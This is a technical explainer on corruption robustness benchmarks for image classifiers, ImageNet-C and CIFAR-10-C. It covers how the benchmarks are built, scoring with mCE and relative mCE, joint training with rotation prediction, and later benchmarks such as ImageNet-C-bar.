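# Corruption robustness benchmarks for image classifiers, and joint training with an auxiliary task as a baseline

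## Image classifiers, changed test images and the models being compared

A corruption robustness benchmark is a set of test photographs deliberately degraded with noise, blur, simulated weather or heavy compression. Researchers use it to measure how much accuracy an image classifier, a program that names the object in a picture, loses because of these changes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the two benchmarks most relevant here, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C.

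Joint training is one way to reduce the accuracy a classifier loses on corrupted images. The network learns a second task alongside classification, typically predicting how far an image has been rotated. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, found that the extra task raised accuracy on corrupted images but hardly changed it on clean ones. Later that year, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, kept training a jointly trained network on the test images themselves, without using the labels. They used joint training without these updates as the control.

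### Outputs, loss and error

A classifier takes the pixel values of an image and outputs one score per class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The *Softmax Regression* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an example with three classes, cat, chicken and dog, whose scores are 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, so the probabilities are 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, and the classifier predicts "chicken".

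Cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. If the classifier gave "chicken" a probability of 0.69 and "dog" a probability of 0.10, the loss is 0.37 if the picture shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog. Each training step takes a small batch of labelled images, computes whether raising or lowering each of the network's adjustable numbers (its parameters) would reduce the average loss, and moves them all slightly in those directions. The process then repeats with the next batch.

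Published results usually give a classifier's error. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) defines top-1 error as the proportion of images that a classifier gets wrong, and top-5 error as the proportion whose correct class is not among the classifier's five most likely guesses. The corruption benchmarks use top-1 error. Accuracy is 100% minus the top-1 error.

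Classifiers are trained on the loss instead of the error because the error changes only when an answer switches between wrong and right, so it has no slope for training to follow. But the loss can fall without any answer changing. Doubling all three scores in the example raises the probability of "chicken" from 0.69 to 0.90 and cuts the loss from 0.37 to 0.11, but the answer is still "chicken". A lower loss is therefore weak evidence of better accuracy, and even weaker when the loss is for a different task.

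### The two image collections

Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes the small dataset, which has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. 50,000 images are for training and 10,000 for testing. The test set has 1,000 images per class, so random guessing would score 10%.

The full ImageNet dataset has about 14 million labelled images, but in this literature the name nearly always means the subset used in an annual recognition contest. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, report that since 2012 this subset has had 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers did not release the test labels, so researchers commonly test on the validation images, and ImageNet-C consists of altered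 copies of those. The classes are much finer than CIFAR-10's. They include 120 dog breeds, and mistaking one breed for another counts as a full error.

### Distribution shift

Researchers usually test a classifier on images from the same source, or statistical distribution, as its training images. Distribution shift occurs when the test images come from a different distribution. In *Larger is not Better*, a survey of corruption robustness, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) give the example of a diagnostic model trained on images from one hospital, which may give inaccurate diagnoses on images from another, although a doctor can work with both.

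Corruptions are a distribution shift that researchers create deliberately by altering existing test images. Adding fog to a photograph of a dog doesn't change its correct label, and researchers can compare a classifier's accuracy on the clean and corrupted versions of the same images. Any drop in accuracy is therefore due to the corruption. With a new set of images, such as one from a second hospital, accuracy might drop just because the cases are harder.

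### Average case and worst case

"Robustness" has two quite different meanings in this field. Hendrycks and Dietterich define the *corruption robustness* of a classifier $f$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right].$$

Here $x$ is an image and $y$ its correct label, both from the ordinary distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $c$ is a corruption from a set $C$. The inner part is the classifier's accuracy on images with corruption $c$. The outer part averages that accuracy over corruptions, ideally weighting each by how often it occurs in the world. In practice, a benchmark has to use a fixed list of corruptions, and ImageNet-C uses 15.

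They set this against *adversarial robustness*, which researchers often write as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

Now $\delta$ is a pattern of small changes to the pixel values, $b$ caps its size, and the minimum selects whichever pattern hurts this particular classifier most. (Taken literally, the formula applies one pattern to every image. Attackers normally craft a new one for each image, and Hendrycks and colleagues put the search inside the average accordingly.)

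Corruptions do not depend on the classifier, so Hendrycks and Dietterich could publish one set of files for everyone to use. An adversarial image is made for a specific classifier, so each new classifier needs a new attack. Corruptions are also easy to see, whereas adversarial noise is typically too faint to notice.

A good score on a corruption benchmark does not show that a classifier is safe against an attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues report that one type of network, with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, classified about 95% of clean images and an average of 72.3% of corrupted ones correctly. Under an attack that could change no pixel value by more than 8 steps out of 255, its accuracy was 0.0%. Training on attacked images raised accuracy under attack to 44.8% but lowered accuracy on clean images to 84.2%.

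### Residual networks and normalization

The classifiers in these experiments are mostly residual networks, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Like other networks for images, a residual network is a stack of convolutional layers. Each layer slides small filters, often 3 by 3, across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The map of one filter's responses is called a channel. Early layers respond to simple things such as edges, and later layers combine those responses into features that are more informative about the object.

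Kaiming He and colleagues wanted to train networks with more layers than training could then handle. On ImageNet, a conventional 34-layer network had an error of 28.54%, higher than the 27.94% of an 18-layer one. They added the input of every few layers to the output of those layers, so that a block computes $y = F(x) + x$ and its layers only have to learn the difference $F(x)$. If a block isn't useful, training can push $F$ towards zero, and the block then passes on its input nearly unchanged. These shortcuts reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.03%.

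Nearly all of such a network extracts features, and only the end of it classifies. In the 18-layer version for ImageNet, the layers reduce an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a 7 by 7 grid with 512 channels. Averaging each channel over the grid gives 512 numbers, and one last layer computes the 1,000 class scores as weighted sums of them. In joint training, a second task can share the feature layers and have its own final layers.

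Normalization layers between the convolutional layers keep the signals in a steady range. For each value $x$, they compute $(x-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ is a mean and $\sigma$ a standard deviation, and then apply a learned scale and offset. Normalization methods differ mainly in which values they use to compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

Batch normalization (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) normalizes each channel using the mean and standard deviation of its values at every position in every image of the current batch. An image's normalized values therefore depend on the other images in the batch. For example, if a filter responds with a value of 5, the normalized value is 2 in a batch where that channel has mean 3 and standard deviation 1, but −0.5 in a batch where it has mean 6 and standard deviation 2.

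That is tolerable in training but undesirable afterwards, when a prediction should depend on the image alone. Ioffe and Szegedy therefore switch to fixed values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, estimated from the training data, once training is over. But those values describe the training images, and Wu and He (2018) point out in *Group Normalization* that the right statistics may change when the data do. Fog or lost contrast can easily shift the mean and spread of a channel.

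Wu and He's alternative, group normalization, uses one image at a time. It divides the channels into 32 groups by default and computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ within each group, the same way in training and testing. They compared the two methods on ImageNet with a 50-layer residual network. With 32 images per processor, batch normalization was slightly better, at 23.6% error against 24.1%. With two images per processor, batch normalization's error rose to 34.7%, while group normalization's stayed at 24.1%. Batch normalization did worse because two images are too few to estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ reliably.

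Batch normalization is even less suitable when test-time training adjusts a network to a single image, because the whole batch then consists of altered copies of that image. Sun and colleagues therefore chose group normalization. They also used it in their baselines, where it performed about as well as batch normalization. If they had changed the normalization only in the network they updated, the comparison would have mixed the effect of that change with the effect of test-time training.

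### Learning from labels that the images supply

People must label the images used to train a classifier. *Self-supervised learning* instead uses labels that a program can make from the images. For example, researchers have removed the colour from photographs and trained networks to restore it, or cut out patches and trained networks to predict their relative position. In both cases, the original image provides the correct answer.

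Rotation prediction is among the simplest of these tasks. Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained a network to predict the rotation. This is a four-class classification problem, so the standard cross-entropy loss works unchanged. Rotating by multiples of 90 degrees only requires flipping and transposing the pixel grid, so it avoids the faint traces that resizing leaves. A network could rely on such traces to get the answer without using the image's content.

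Gidaris and colleagues argue that predicting an image's rotation teaches a network about objects because it can hardly solve the task without finding the main object, recognising its type and orientation, and comparing these with how such objects usually appear in photographs. The argument depends on people taking pictures the right way up, and it does not hold for round objects.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 support this fairly well. They trained the first two of a network's three blocks only to predict rotations, then froze them and trained the last block with class labels. Accuracy was 91.16%, against 92.80% for the same network trained with labels throughout. A similar classifier on top of frozen blocks with random weights reached 72.50%. The early layers can evidently learn most of what they need for recognising objects by predicting rotations, at least on small images with ten classes.

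In joint training, the network learns classification and an *auxiliary task*, rotation prediction, from the same images. A program generates the rotation labels by rotating the images, so it can compute the rotation loss on an unlabelled test image, but not the classification loss, which requires a class label.

### Three models and two effects

Sun and colleagues compare three models with the same basic architecture. The *plain baseline* learns only classification. The *jointly trained model* learns classification and rotation prediction by minimising the sum of the two losses. Both models' parameters stay fixed during testing. *Test-time training* starts from the jointly trained model's parameters and adjusts the shared feature layers to lower the rotation loss on each test image before classifying it. The standard version undoes the adjustment after each image, and the online version carries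 it over to the next.

Comparing only the plain baseline with test-time training would leave the cause of any gain open, since the two differ both in how they learned and in what happens during the test. The jointly trained model splits the gain in two:

gain of test-time training over the plain baseline = (joint training − plain baseline) + (test-time training − joint training)

The first bracket is the training effect and the second is the test-time effect. Their sizes are hard to predict. On the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, Sun and colleagues measured an error of 8.9% for the plain baseline and 8.1% for joint training, and test-time training reduced it by a further 0.2 points. Joint training therefore accounted for about four fifths of the improvement. On video frames showing seven of the CIFAR-10 classes, accuracy was 41.4% for the plain baseline, 42.4% for joint training and 45.2%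 for the standard version of test-time training, so updating accounted for most of the gain.

The comparison does not include a network that learned only classification and then adapts through rotation prediction. Such a network would have no trained rotation branch to supply a useful signal. The second bracket therefore measures how much updating adds to a network that has already had joint training, not how much it would help an ordinary classifier.

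## How ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C are built and scored

Testing a classifier on ImageNet-C or CIFAR-10-C produces 75 error rates, one for each combination of corruption and severity. Researchers reduce these to a single score in several ways, and the choice of method can change which of two classifiers ranks higher. The ranking can also depend on how the corrupted images were generated and saved.

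### Fifteen corruptions at five strengths

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. This produced 75 altered copies of the set, or 3.75 million images, each with the label of its original. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists the images as 224 by 224 pixels. CIFAR-10-C applies the same 15 corruptions at five severities to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which produces 750,000 images.

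The corruptions form four groups, and most of them imitate something that happens to real photographs:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, as in low light; shot noise, which arises because light comes in discrete particles; and impulse noise, the coloured specks that bit errors can cause.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion (the camera moves quickly) and zoom (the camera moves rapidly towards the object).
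- Weather: snow, frost on the lens, fog, and brightness, which varies with daylight.
- Digital: contrast, elastic transformation (stretching or squeezing small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression.

Real corruptions vary even at a fixed strength, so the programs include some randomness. Each image gets its own fog cloud, for example.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also made one extra corruption per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation. Researchers can use these four to tune a method before the final test. For ImageNet-C they are a separate validation set, but Wang and colleagues count all 19 corruptions as part of the CIFAR version. CIFAR-10-C averages in different papers therefore don't always cover the same corruptions.

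### What the programs do to an image

YAMLE, a machine-learning software package, includes an adapted version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's code, with severity settings for large and small images. Many of the corruptions take only a few lines of arithmetic.

The Gaussian noise program rescales pixel values to between 0 and 1, adds a random number from a normal distribution to each, and clips the results to that range. The severity level sets the standard deviation of the noise. On ImageNet, it is 0.08 at level 1, or about 20 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. At level 5 it is 0.38, which is enough noise to clip nearly a fifth of mid-grey values (0.5).

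The contrast program computes the image's mean value $m$ for each colour and moves every pixel value $x$ towards it:

$$x' = (x-m)\,k + m.$$

The factor $k$ is 0.4 at level 1 and 0.05 at level 5. At level 5, a value 0.4 above the mean ends up 0.02 above it, or about 5 steps out of 255.

JPEG compression is simpler still. The program saves the image at a low quality setting and opens it again.

| Setting | Images | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
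|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation | ImageNet | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Contrast, factor $k$ | ImageNet | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| JPEG, quality setting | ImageNet | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 80 | 65 | 58 | 50 | 40 |

The same severity level means different things on the two benchmarks. The strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C is weaker than level 2 in ImageNet-C, and its strongest JPEG compression uses a higher quality setting than ImageNet-C's mildest. Gentler settings suit 32-by-32 images, which have less detail to lose, but a level-5 result on one benchmark is a poor guide to level 5 on the other. In an early draft of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, Hendrycks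 and Dietterich (2018) reported that results on 32-by-32 images do not predict corruption robustness on larger ones.

### The rule against training on the test corruptions

In their 2018 draft, Hendrycks and Dietterich barred researchers from training a network on any of the 75 corruptions. In the published paper, they only discourage it, and ask researchers who do it to say so clearly. They allow training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with the usual cropping and mirroring of images.

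The benchmark is meant to measure how well a classifier handles corruptions that are new to it. People handle new corruptions easily, such as an unfamiliar Instagram filter. A network trained on the benchmark's fog would presumably do well on that fog, which would lead researchers to overestimate how well it handles corruptions outside the benchmark.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) shows that the benefit of training on noise can be narrow. Ford and colleagues trained Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on images with added Gaussian noise. Averaged over the five severities, its accuracy on Gaussian noise was 67.5%, compared with 40.3% for the same network with ordinary training. Accuracy rose by almost 29 points each on shot and impulse noise, but by only 3 points on defocus blur, and it fell by about 6 points on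 fog and contrast.

So the three noise corruptions are close to being one test, although they make up a fifth of the benchmark. This might seem to leave a loophole, since the rule permits uniform noise. When Hendrycks and Dietterich tried something like it, however, it failed. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, to give similar outputs with and without uniform noise, and it did worse on ImageNet-C at every setting they tried. (The noise was weak, at most 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1.)

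Researchers interpret the rule differently. The training method in *AugMix* (2019) mixes several randomly altered versions of each image, but leaves out changes to contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness because they might overlap with the test corruptions. Rusak, Schott and colleagues trained on Gaussian noise, which is one of the test corruptions, and report in their code repository, *game of noise*, that this was enough to beat the best earlier methods. The benchmark's public leaderboard, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, includes entries from both groups but has no column for whether a method trained on a test corruption.

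### Stored and freshly corrupted images

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. Ford and colleagues tested a noise-trained network on level 5 Gaussian noise. It classified 57% of images correctly when they applied the noise in memory, but only 10% when they used the downloaded ImageNet-C files. They attribute the whole drop to compression artifacts, which people can hardly see.

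The ordinary network lost much less accuracy. Over all five levels of Gaussian noise, its accuracy fell from 40.3% on fresh images to 36.6% on stored ones, while the noise-trained network's fell from 67.5% to 40.3%. Noise training therefore appeared to add 27 points on fresh images and less than 4 on stored ones.

Which network scores higher can also depend on whether the images are fresh or come from the stored files. At level 2 of contrast, the noise-trained network scored lower than the other network on fresh images (60.6% against 63.4%) but higher on the stored files (57.3% against 55.6%).

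In the instructions that Ecosyste.ms copied, Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly prefer the stored files, because everyone then tests on identical images. This makes scores comparable, but the ImageNet-C noise scores measure performance on images with noise followed by compression. CIFAR-10-C avoids this problem because its files store the pixel values as plain arrays, with no added compression.

### Severity levels that do not get steadily harder

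Glass blur on CIFAR-10-C is the clearest case. It blurs the image, swaps pixels with random near neighbours, and blurs the image again. In YAMLE's settings for small images, levels 1 to 3 use one round of swapping, with blur widths of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.4 pixels. Level 4 uses two rounds, but the blur width drops back to 0.25 pixels. Level 5 uses two rounds and a width of 0.4 pixels.

The errors follow the same pattern. The jointly trained model of Sun and colleagues had errors of 40.5%, 39.2%, 37.9%, 50.2% and 48.5% at levels 1 to 5, and the plain baseline had 44.0%, 42.6%, 41.7%, 52.5% and 51.7%. More rounds of swapping made the images harder to classify, while more blur made them slightly easier when the number of rounds stayed the same. The swapping probably causes most of the distortion, and the blur smooths out some of it.

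Other corruptions have smaller irregularities. The jointly trained model's error on snow fell from 21.2% at level 2 to 18.4% at level 3. Its error on motion blur was almost the same at levels 3 and 4, at 20.8% and 20.7%, because both levels use the same blur width and differ only in how far out the program cuts off the blur's faint tail.

An average over all five levels does not depend on their order, so these quirks don't distort it. They matter to anyone who plots error against severity or treats level 1 as a mild test. At level 1, the jointly trained model's error was 8.1% on brightness, the same as on clean images, but 40.5% on glass blur. Glass blur accounts for a third of all the error that level-1 corruptions add.

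### Corruption error and mCE

Hendrycks and Dietterich score a classifier by comparing it with AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. If $E^{f}_{s,c}$ is the top-1 error of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the *corruption error* is

$$\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet has an mCE of 100% by definition, and lower is better.

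| Corruption | AlexNet's error, mean of five levels (%) | ResNet-50's CE (%) | ResNet-50's relative CE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 104 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 107 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 107 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 97 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 126 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 107 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 110 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 101 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 97 |
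| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 62 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 89 |
| Elastic | 64.6 | 85 | 146 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 111 |
| JPEG | 60.7 | 77 | 132 |

ResNet-50's 15 corruption errors add up to 1,153, for a mean of 76.9%. The published mCE is 76.7%, and the difference comes from rounding in the 15 values.

An mCE of 76.7% means that ResNet-50 makes about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it gets 76.7% of corrupted images wrong. Its actual error on a corruption is the product of the two columns, which is 0.80 × 88.6 = 70.9% for Gaussian noise and 0.57 × 56.5 = 32.2% for brightness. Its average error over all 15 corruptions is 61.0%. *game of noise* reports nearly the same error on ImageNet-C, 60.8% (an accuracy of 39.2%), for a model with an mCE of 76.7.

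Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's error because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, hides an object more than a change of brightness does. But the division also gives the corruptions different weights, so a percentage point of error on brightness counts about 1.6 times as much as one on Gaussian noise. Reducing the error on brightness by one point lowers its corruption error by 1/56.5, or 1.77 points, and the mCE by 0.118 points. The same reduction on Gaussian noise lowers its corruption error by 1/88.6, or 1.13 points, and the mCE by 0.075 points.

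This can reverse a comparison. If a new training method lowers a classifier's error on brightness by 5 points and raises it on Gaussian noise by 7, its plain average error rises by 0.13 points, but its mCE improves by 0.06.

Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline could replace AlexNet, even one that is always wrong, which would make the mCE a plain average. Each choice gives a usable score but weights the corruptions differently, and AlexNet gives more weight to improvements on brightness, JPEG and elastic transformation.

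Differences of a few points between papers on the leaderboard can easily come from their baselines. Patch Uniform, a method by Lopes and colleagues, is listed at 74.3%, which is 2.4 points lower than the leaderboard's ResNet-50 baseline of 76.7%. But according to Ecosyste.ms' copy, Lopes and colleagues' own ResNet-50 started at 80.6%, so their method lowered it by 6.3 points.

### Relative mCE, and two networks that trade places

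A classifier can have a low mCE just because it is good at classifying images in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore add a second score that counts only the extra error due to corruption:

$$\text{relative CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{f}_{s,c}-E^{f}_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}.$$

(Their printed formula leaves out the inner brackets, which Wang and colleagues restore.) The relative mCE is again the average over 15 corruptions.

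ResNet-50 has a clean error of 23.9% and AlexNet 43.5%. Gaussian noise raises ResNet-50's error by 70.9 − 23.9 = 47.0 points and AlexNet's by 88.6 − 43.5 = 45.1, so ResNet-50's relative corruption error is 47.0 / 45.1 = 104%. For JPEG compression, the increases are 22.8 and 17.2 points. ResNet-50 still makes fewer errors than AlexNet on compressed images, but its error rises by about a third more. Its relative corruption error averages 105.0% over the 15 corruptions.

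DenseNet-121 is a network in which each layer also receives the outputs of many earlier layers. Its clean error is 25.6%, slightly worse than ResNet-50's, but it does better on corrupted images. Its mCE is 73.4%, compared with 76.7% for ResNet-50, and its relative mCE is 92.8%, compared with 105.0%.

DenseNet-121's 12-point lead in relative mCE makes it look better than it is. Its mCE is 3.3 points lower, which corresponds to roughly 2.6 points less error on corrupted images. Its clean error is 1.7 points higher, which also narrows the gap between clean and corrupted error. About two fifths of its lead in relative mCE therefore comes from being worse on clean images.

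A classifier that guesses at random has the same error on clean and corrupted images, so its relative mCE is zero, which is as low as the score normally gets. The relative score is therefore meaningful only alongside the clean error.

Relative mCE weights the corruptions more unevenly than mCE does. Brightness raises AlexNet's error by 13.0 points and Gaussian noise by 45.1, so a point of error on brightness counts about 3.5 times as much as one on Gaussian noise.

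### From AlexNet to ResNet

Hendrycks and Dietterich used both scores to ask whether better image classifiers had also become more robust.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE (%) | Relative mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
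| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell by almost half and mCE by almost a quarter, but relative mCE went from 100.0% to 105.0%. "Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" concluded that robustness itself had barely changed, and that the lower mCE mostly reflected better overall accuracy.

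This conclusion depends on measuring the loss by subtraction. Averaged over the corruptions, AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% to about 21% and ResNet-50's from 76.1% to about 39%, a loss of 35 to 37 points for each. But AlexNet keeps only 37% of its clean accuracy, while ResNet-50 keeps 52%, so by that measure robustness improved a good deal. Neither measure is obviously right, since a classifier with higher clean accuracy also has more to lose.

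The stable average also combines large changes in both directions. ResNet-50's accuracy loss is 62% of AlexNet's on brightness and 79% on fog, but 146% on elastic transformation and 132% on JPEG compression.

And the finding applies only up to ResNet. The newer DenseNet and ResNeXt networks in the table have relative scores well below 100%, and within each family the larger network did better. ResNeXt-50 and DenseNet-161 have the same clean error as each other and only one point less than ResNet-50, yet their mCE is 8 to 10 points lower. (Size did not keep helping indefinitely. Wang and colleagues later found negligible gains in robustness from models with more than 100 million parameters.)

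Hendrycks and Dietterich also tried changing the images before classification. Removing noise with a standard filter raised ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 82.1%. They suggest that the filter also removed fine detail from images without noise, and that this harm outweighed the benefit on noisy images. A test with noise alone might have made the filter look useful. Evening out local contrast improved the mCE to 74.5%.

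New training methods have since changed robustness far more than accuracy. The best entry in Ecosyste.ms's copy of the leaderboard combines two ways of altering training images. It lowered ResNet-50's mCE to 53.6%, and its clean error of 24.2% was slightly higher than the baseline's.

### Plain averages and level 5 alone

On CIFAR-10-C, researchers commonly skip the division by AlexNet's error and report the average error rate over all corruptions and severity levels, so the score is an actual error rate, unlike an mCE. The jointly trained model of Sun and colleagues has an average error rate of 22.8%.

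Papers use the name "Mean Corruption Error" for different quantities. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) uses it for a plain average on CIFAR-100-C, the version with 100 classes, and describes 15 corruptions. It gives 29.9% as the lowest published result, for a method from *Puzzle Mix* (2020). The figures in *Puzzle Mix* work out to 29.9%, but that paper describes the dataset as having 19 corruptions. This result is not comparable with an mCE on ImageNet-C, and even other plain averages may cover a different list of corruptions.

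Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C results are another example. They average over 15 corruptions, but speckle noise and Gaussian blur replace Gaussian noise and frost.

Their results also show that an average can hide losses on individual corruptions. Training on attacked images raised average accuracy from 76.3% to 80.9%, but accuracy fell from 90.4% to 72.7% on fog and from 92.2% to 77.0% on contrast. Someone who needs a classifier for foggy roads would choose the network with the lower average. This is true of both plain averages and mCE, and the losses appear only in the separate results for each corruption.

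Sun and colleagues present their main results at level 5 only and put the other levels in an appendix. Using one level cuts the number of test images to a fifth, which helps with methods that do extra computation on every image. It also makes the errors look larger, since the jointly trained model's average error rose from 14.6% at level 1 to 21.8% at level 3 and 33.3% at level 5.

The ranking at level 5 may not hold at lower levels. Sun and colleagues also tested Adversarial Logit Pairing, a training method meant to protect against adversarial attacks. At level 5 its average error was 30.0%, compared with 34.6% for the plain baseline. The two were about equal at level 3, and at level 1 the baseline had the lower error, 15.5% against 17.9%. On clean images, Adversarial Logit Pairing had an error of 16.5%, almost twice the baseline's 8.9%.

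Another problem with level 5 on ImageNet-C is that many classifiers fail almost completely. The plain baseline, an 18-layer network, correctly classified 1.3% of images with Gaussian noise, 2.0% with shot noise and 43.9% with changed brightness. Its average accuracy over the 15 corruptions was 13.4%, and more than a fifth of its correct answers were on the brightness images. When accuracy is this close to zero, the scores of two fixed networks on noise can hardly differ, even if one network is much better at the milder levels that a camera is more likely to produce.

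### ImageNet-P and the flip rate

Hendrycks and Dietterich published a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, to measure how stable a classifier's predictions are under very small image changes. Each test image becomes a short sequence of more than 30 frames in which, for example, the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time, tilts slightly or gets gradually brighter. The *flip probability* is the share of consecutive frames between which the predicted class changes. For noise, where the frames have no natural order, each noisy frame is compared with the clean first one. The *flip rate* is the classifier's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate is the average over all ten types of perturbation. When the object's size changed slightly from frame to frame, an 18-layer residual network's prediction changed 15.6% of the time and AlexNet's 23.5%, so the residual network's flip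 rate was 66%. ResNet-50's mean flip rate was 58.0%, so residual networks improved on AlexNet much more clearly by this measure than by relative mCE. However, the calculation doesn't use the correct labels, so a classifier that predicted the same class for every image would have a flip rate of zero.

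## Later corruption benchmarks and what their scores predict

A good score on ImageNet-C matters only if it predicts good performance on other images. Later researchers have tested this with corruptions unlike the original 15 and with ordinary photographs from new sources. Their results conflict, largely because they chose different images.

### Training images that resemble the test corruptions

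Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions themselves. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed that a network can also benefit from training on images that merely look similar to the corrupted ones. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different kinds of altered images (*data augmentation*) and tested them on motion blur, which none of the networks had seen. Geometric changes, such as shifting the picture, helped a good deal, but colour changes did not help. The training program overlaid several altered copies of each image, and overlaying shifted copies makes a picture look blurred.

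To measure such similarities, they used the last hidden layer of an ordinarily trained network. If $\hat f(x)$ is that layer's output for an image $x$, a transformation $t$ changes it on average by

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big].$$

Two transformations count as similar if they change the features in nearly the same way, even if they alter different pixels. The *minimal sample distance* between an augmentation method and a corruption is

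$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|.$$

Here $A$ is a sample of 100,000 alterations that the method can produce, and $\mathbb{E}_c$ averages over 100 random instances of the corruption.

Taking the minimum means that a single alteration out of 100,000 sets the distance, which is reasonable because networks need very few similar examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise was almost zero. A distance between averages would have grown steadily as that share fell, so it would have predicted the error badly.

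They then tried 512 augmentation methods, one for every subset of nine basic transformations. On 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. Some similarities are easy to miss. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, is close to glass blur, probably because glass blur shuffles pixels.

Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to see what happens without this similarity. They wrote 30 new corruptions and kept ten that were far from ImageNet-C in feature space, including sparkles, concentric sine waves and a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture. They matched the difficulty to ImageNet-C for a normally trained network, and fixed the selection before looking at any augmentation method's results.

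| Training of ResNet-50 | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Share of the improvement kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 41 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55 |

(AutoAugment searches for the mix of alterations that gives the best clean accuracy. ANT trains on noise that a program has learned to make difficult for the classifier. DeepAugment passes training images through image-processing networks whose internal workings it has randomly disturbed.)

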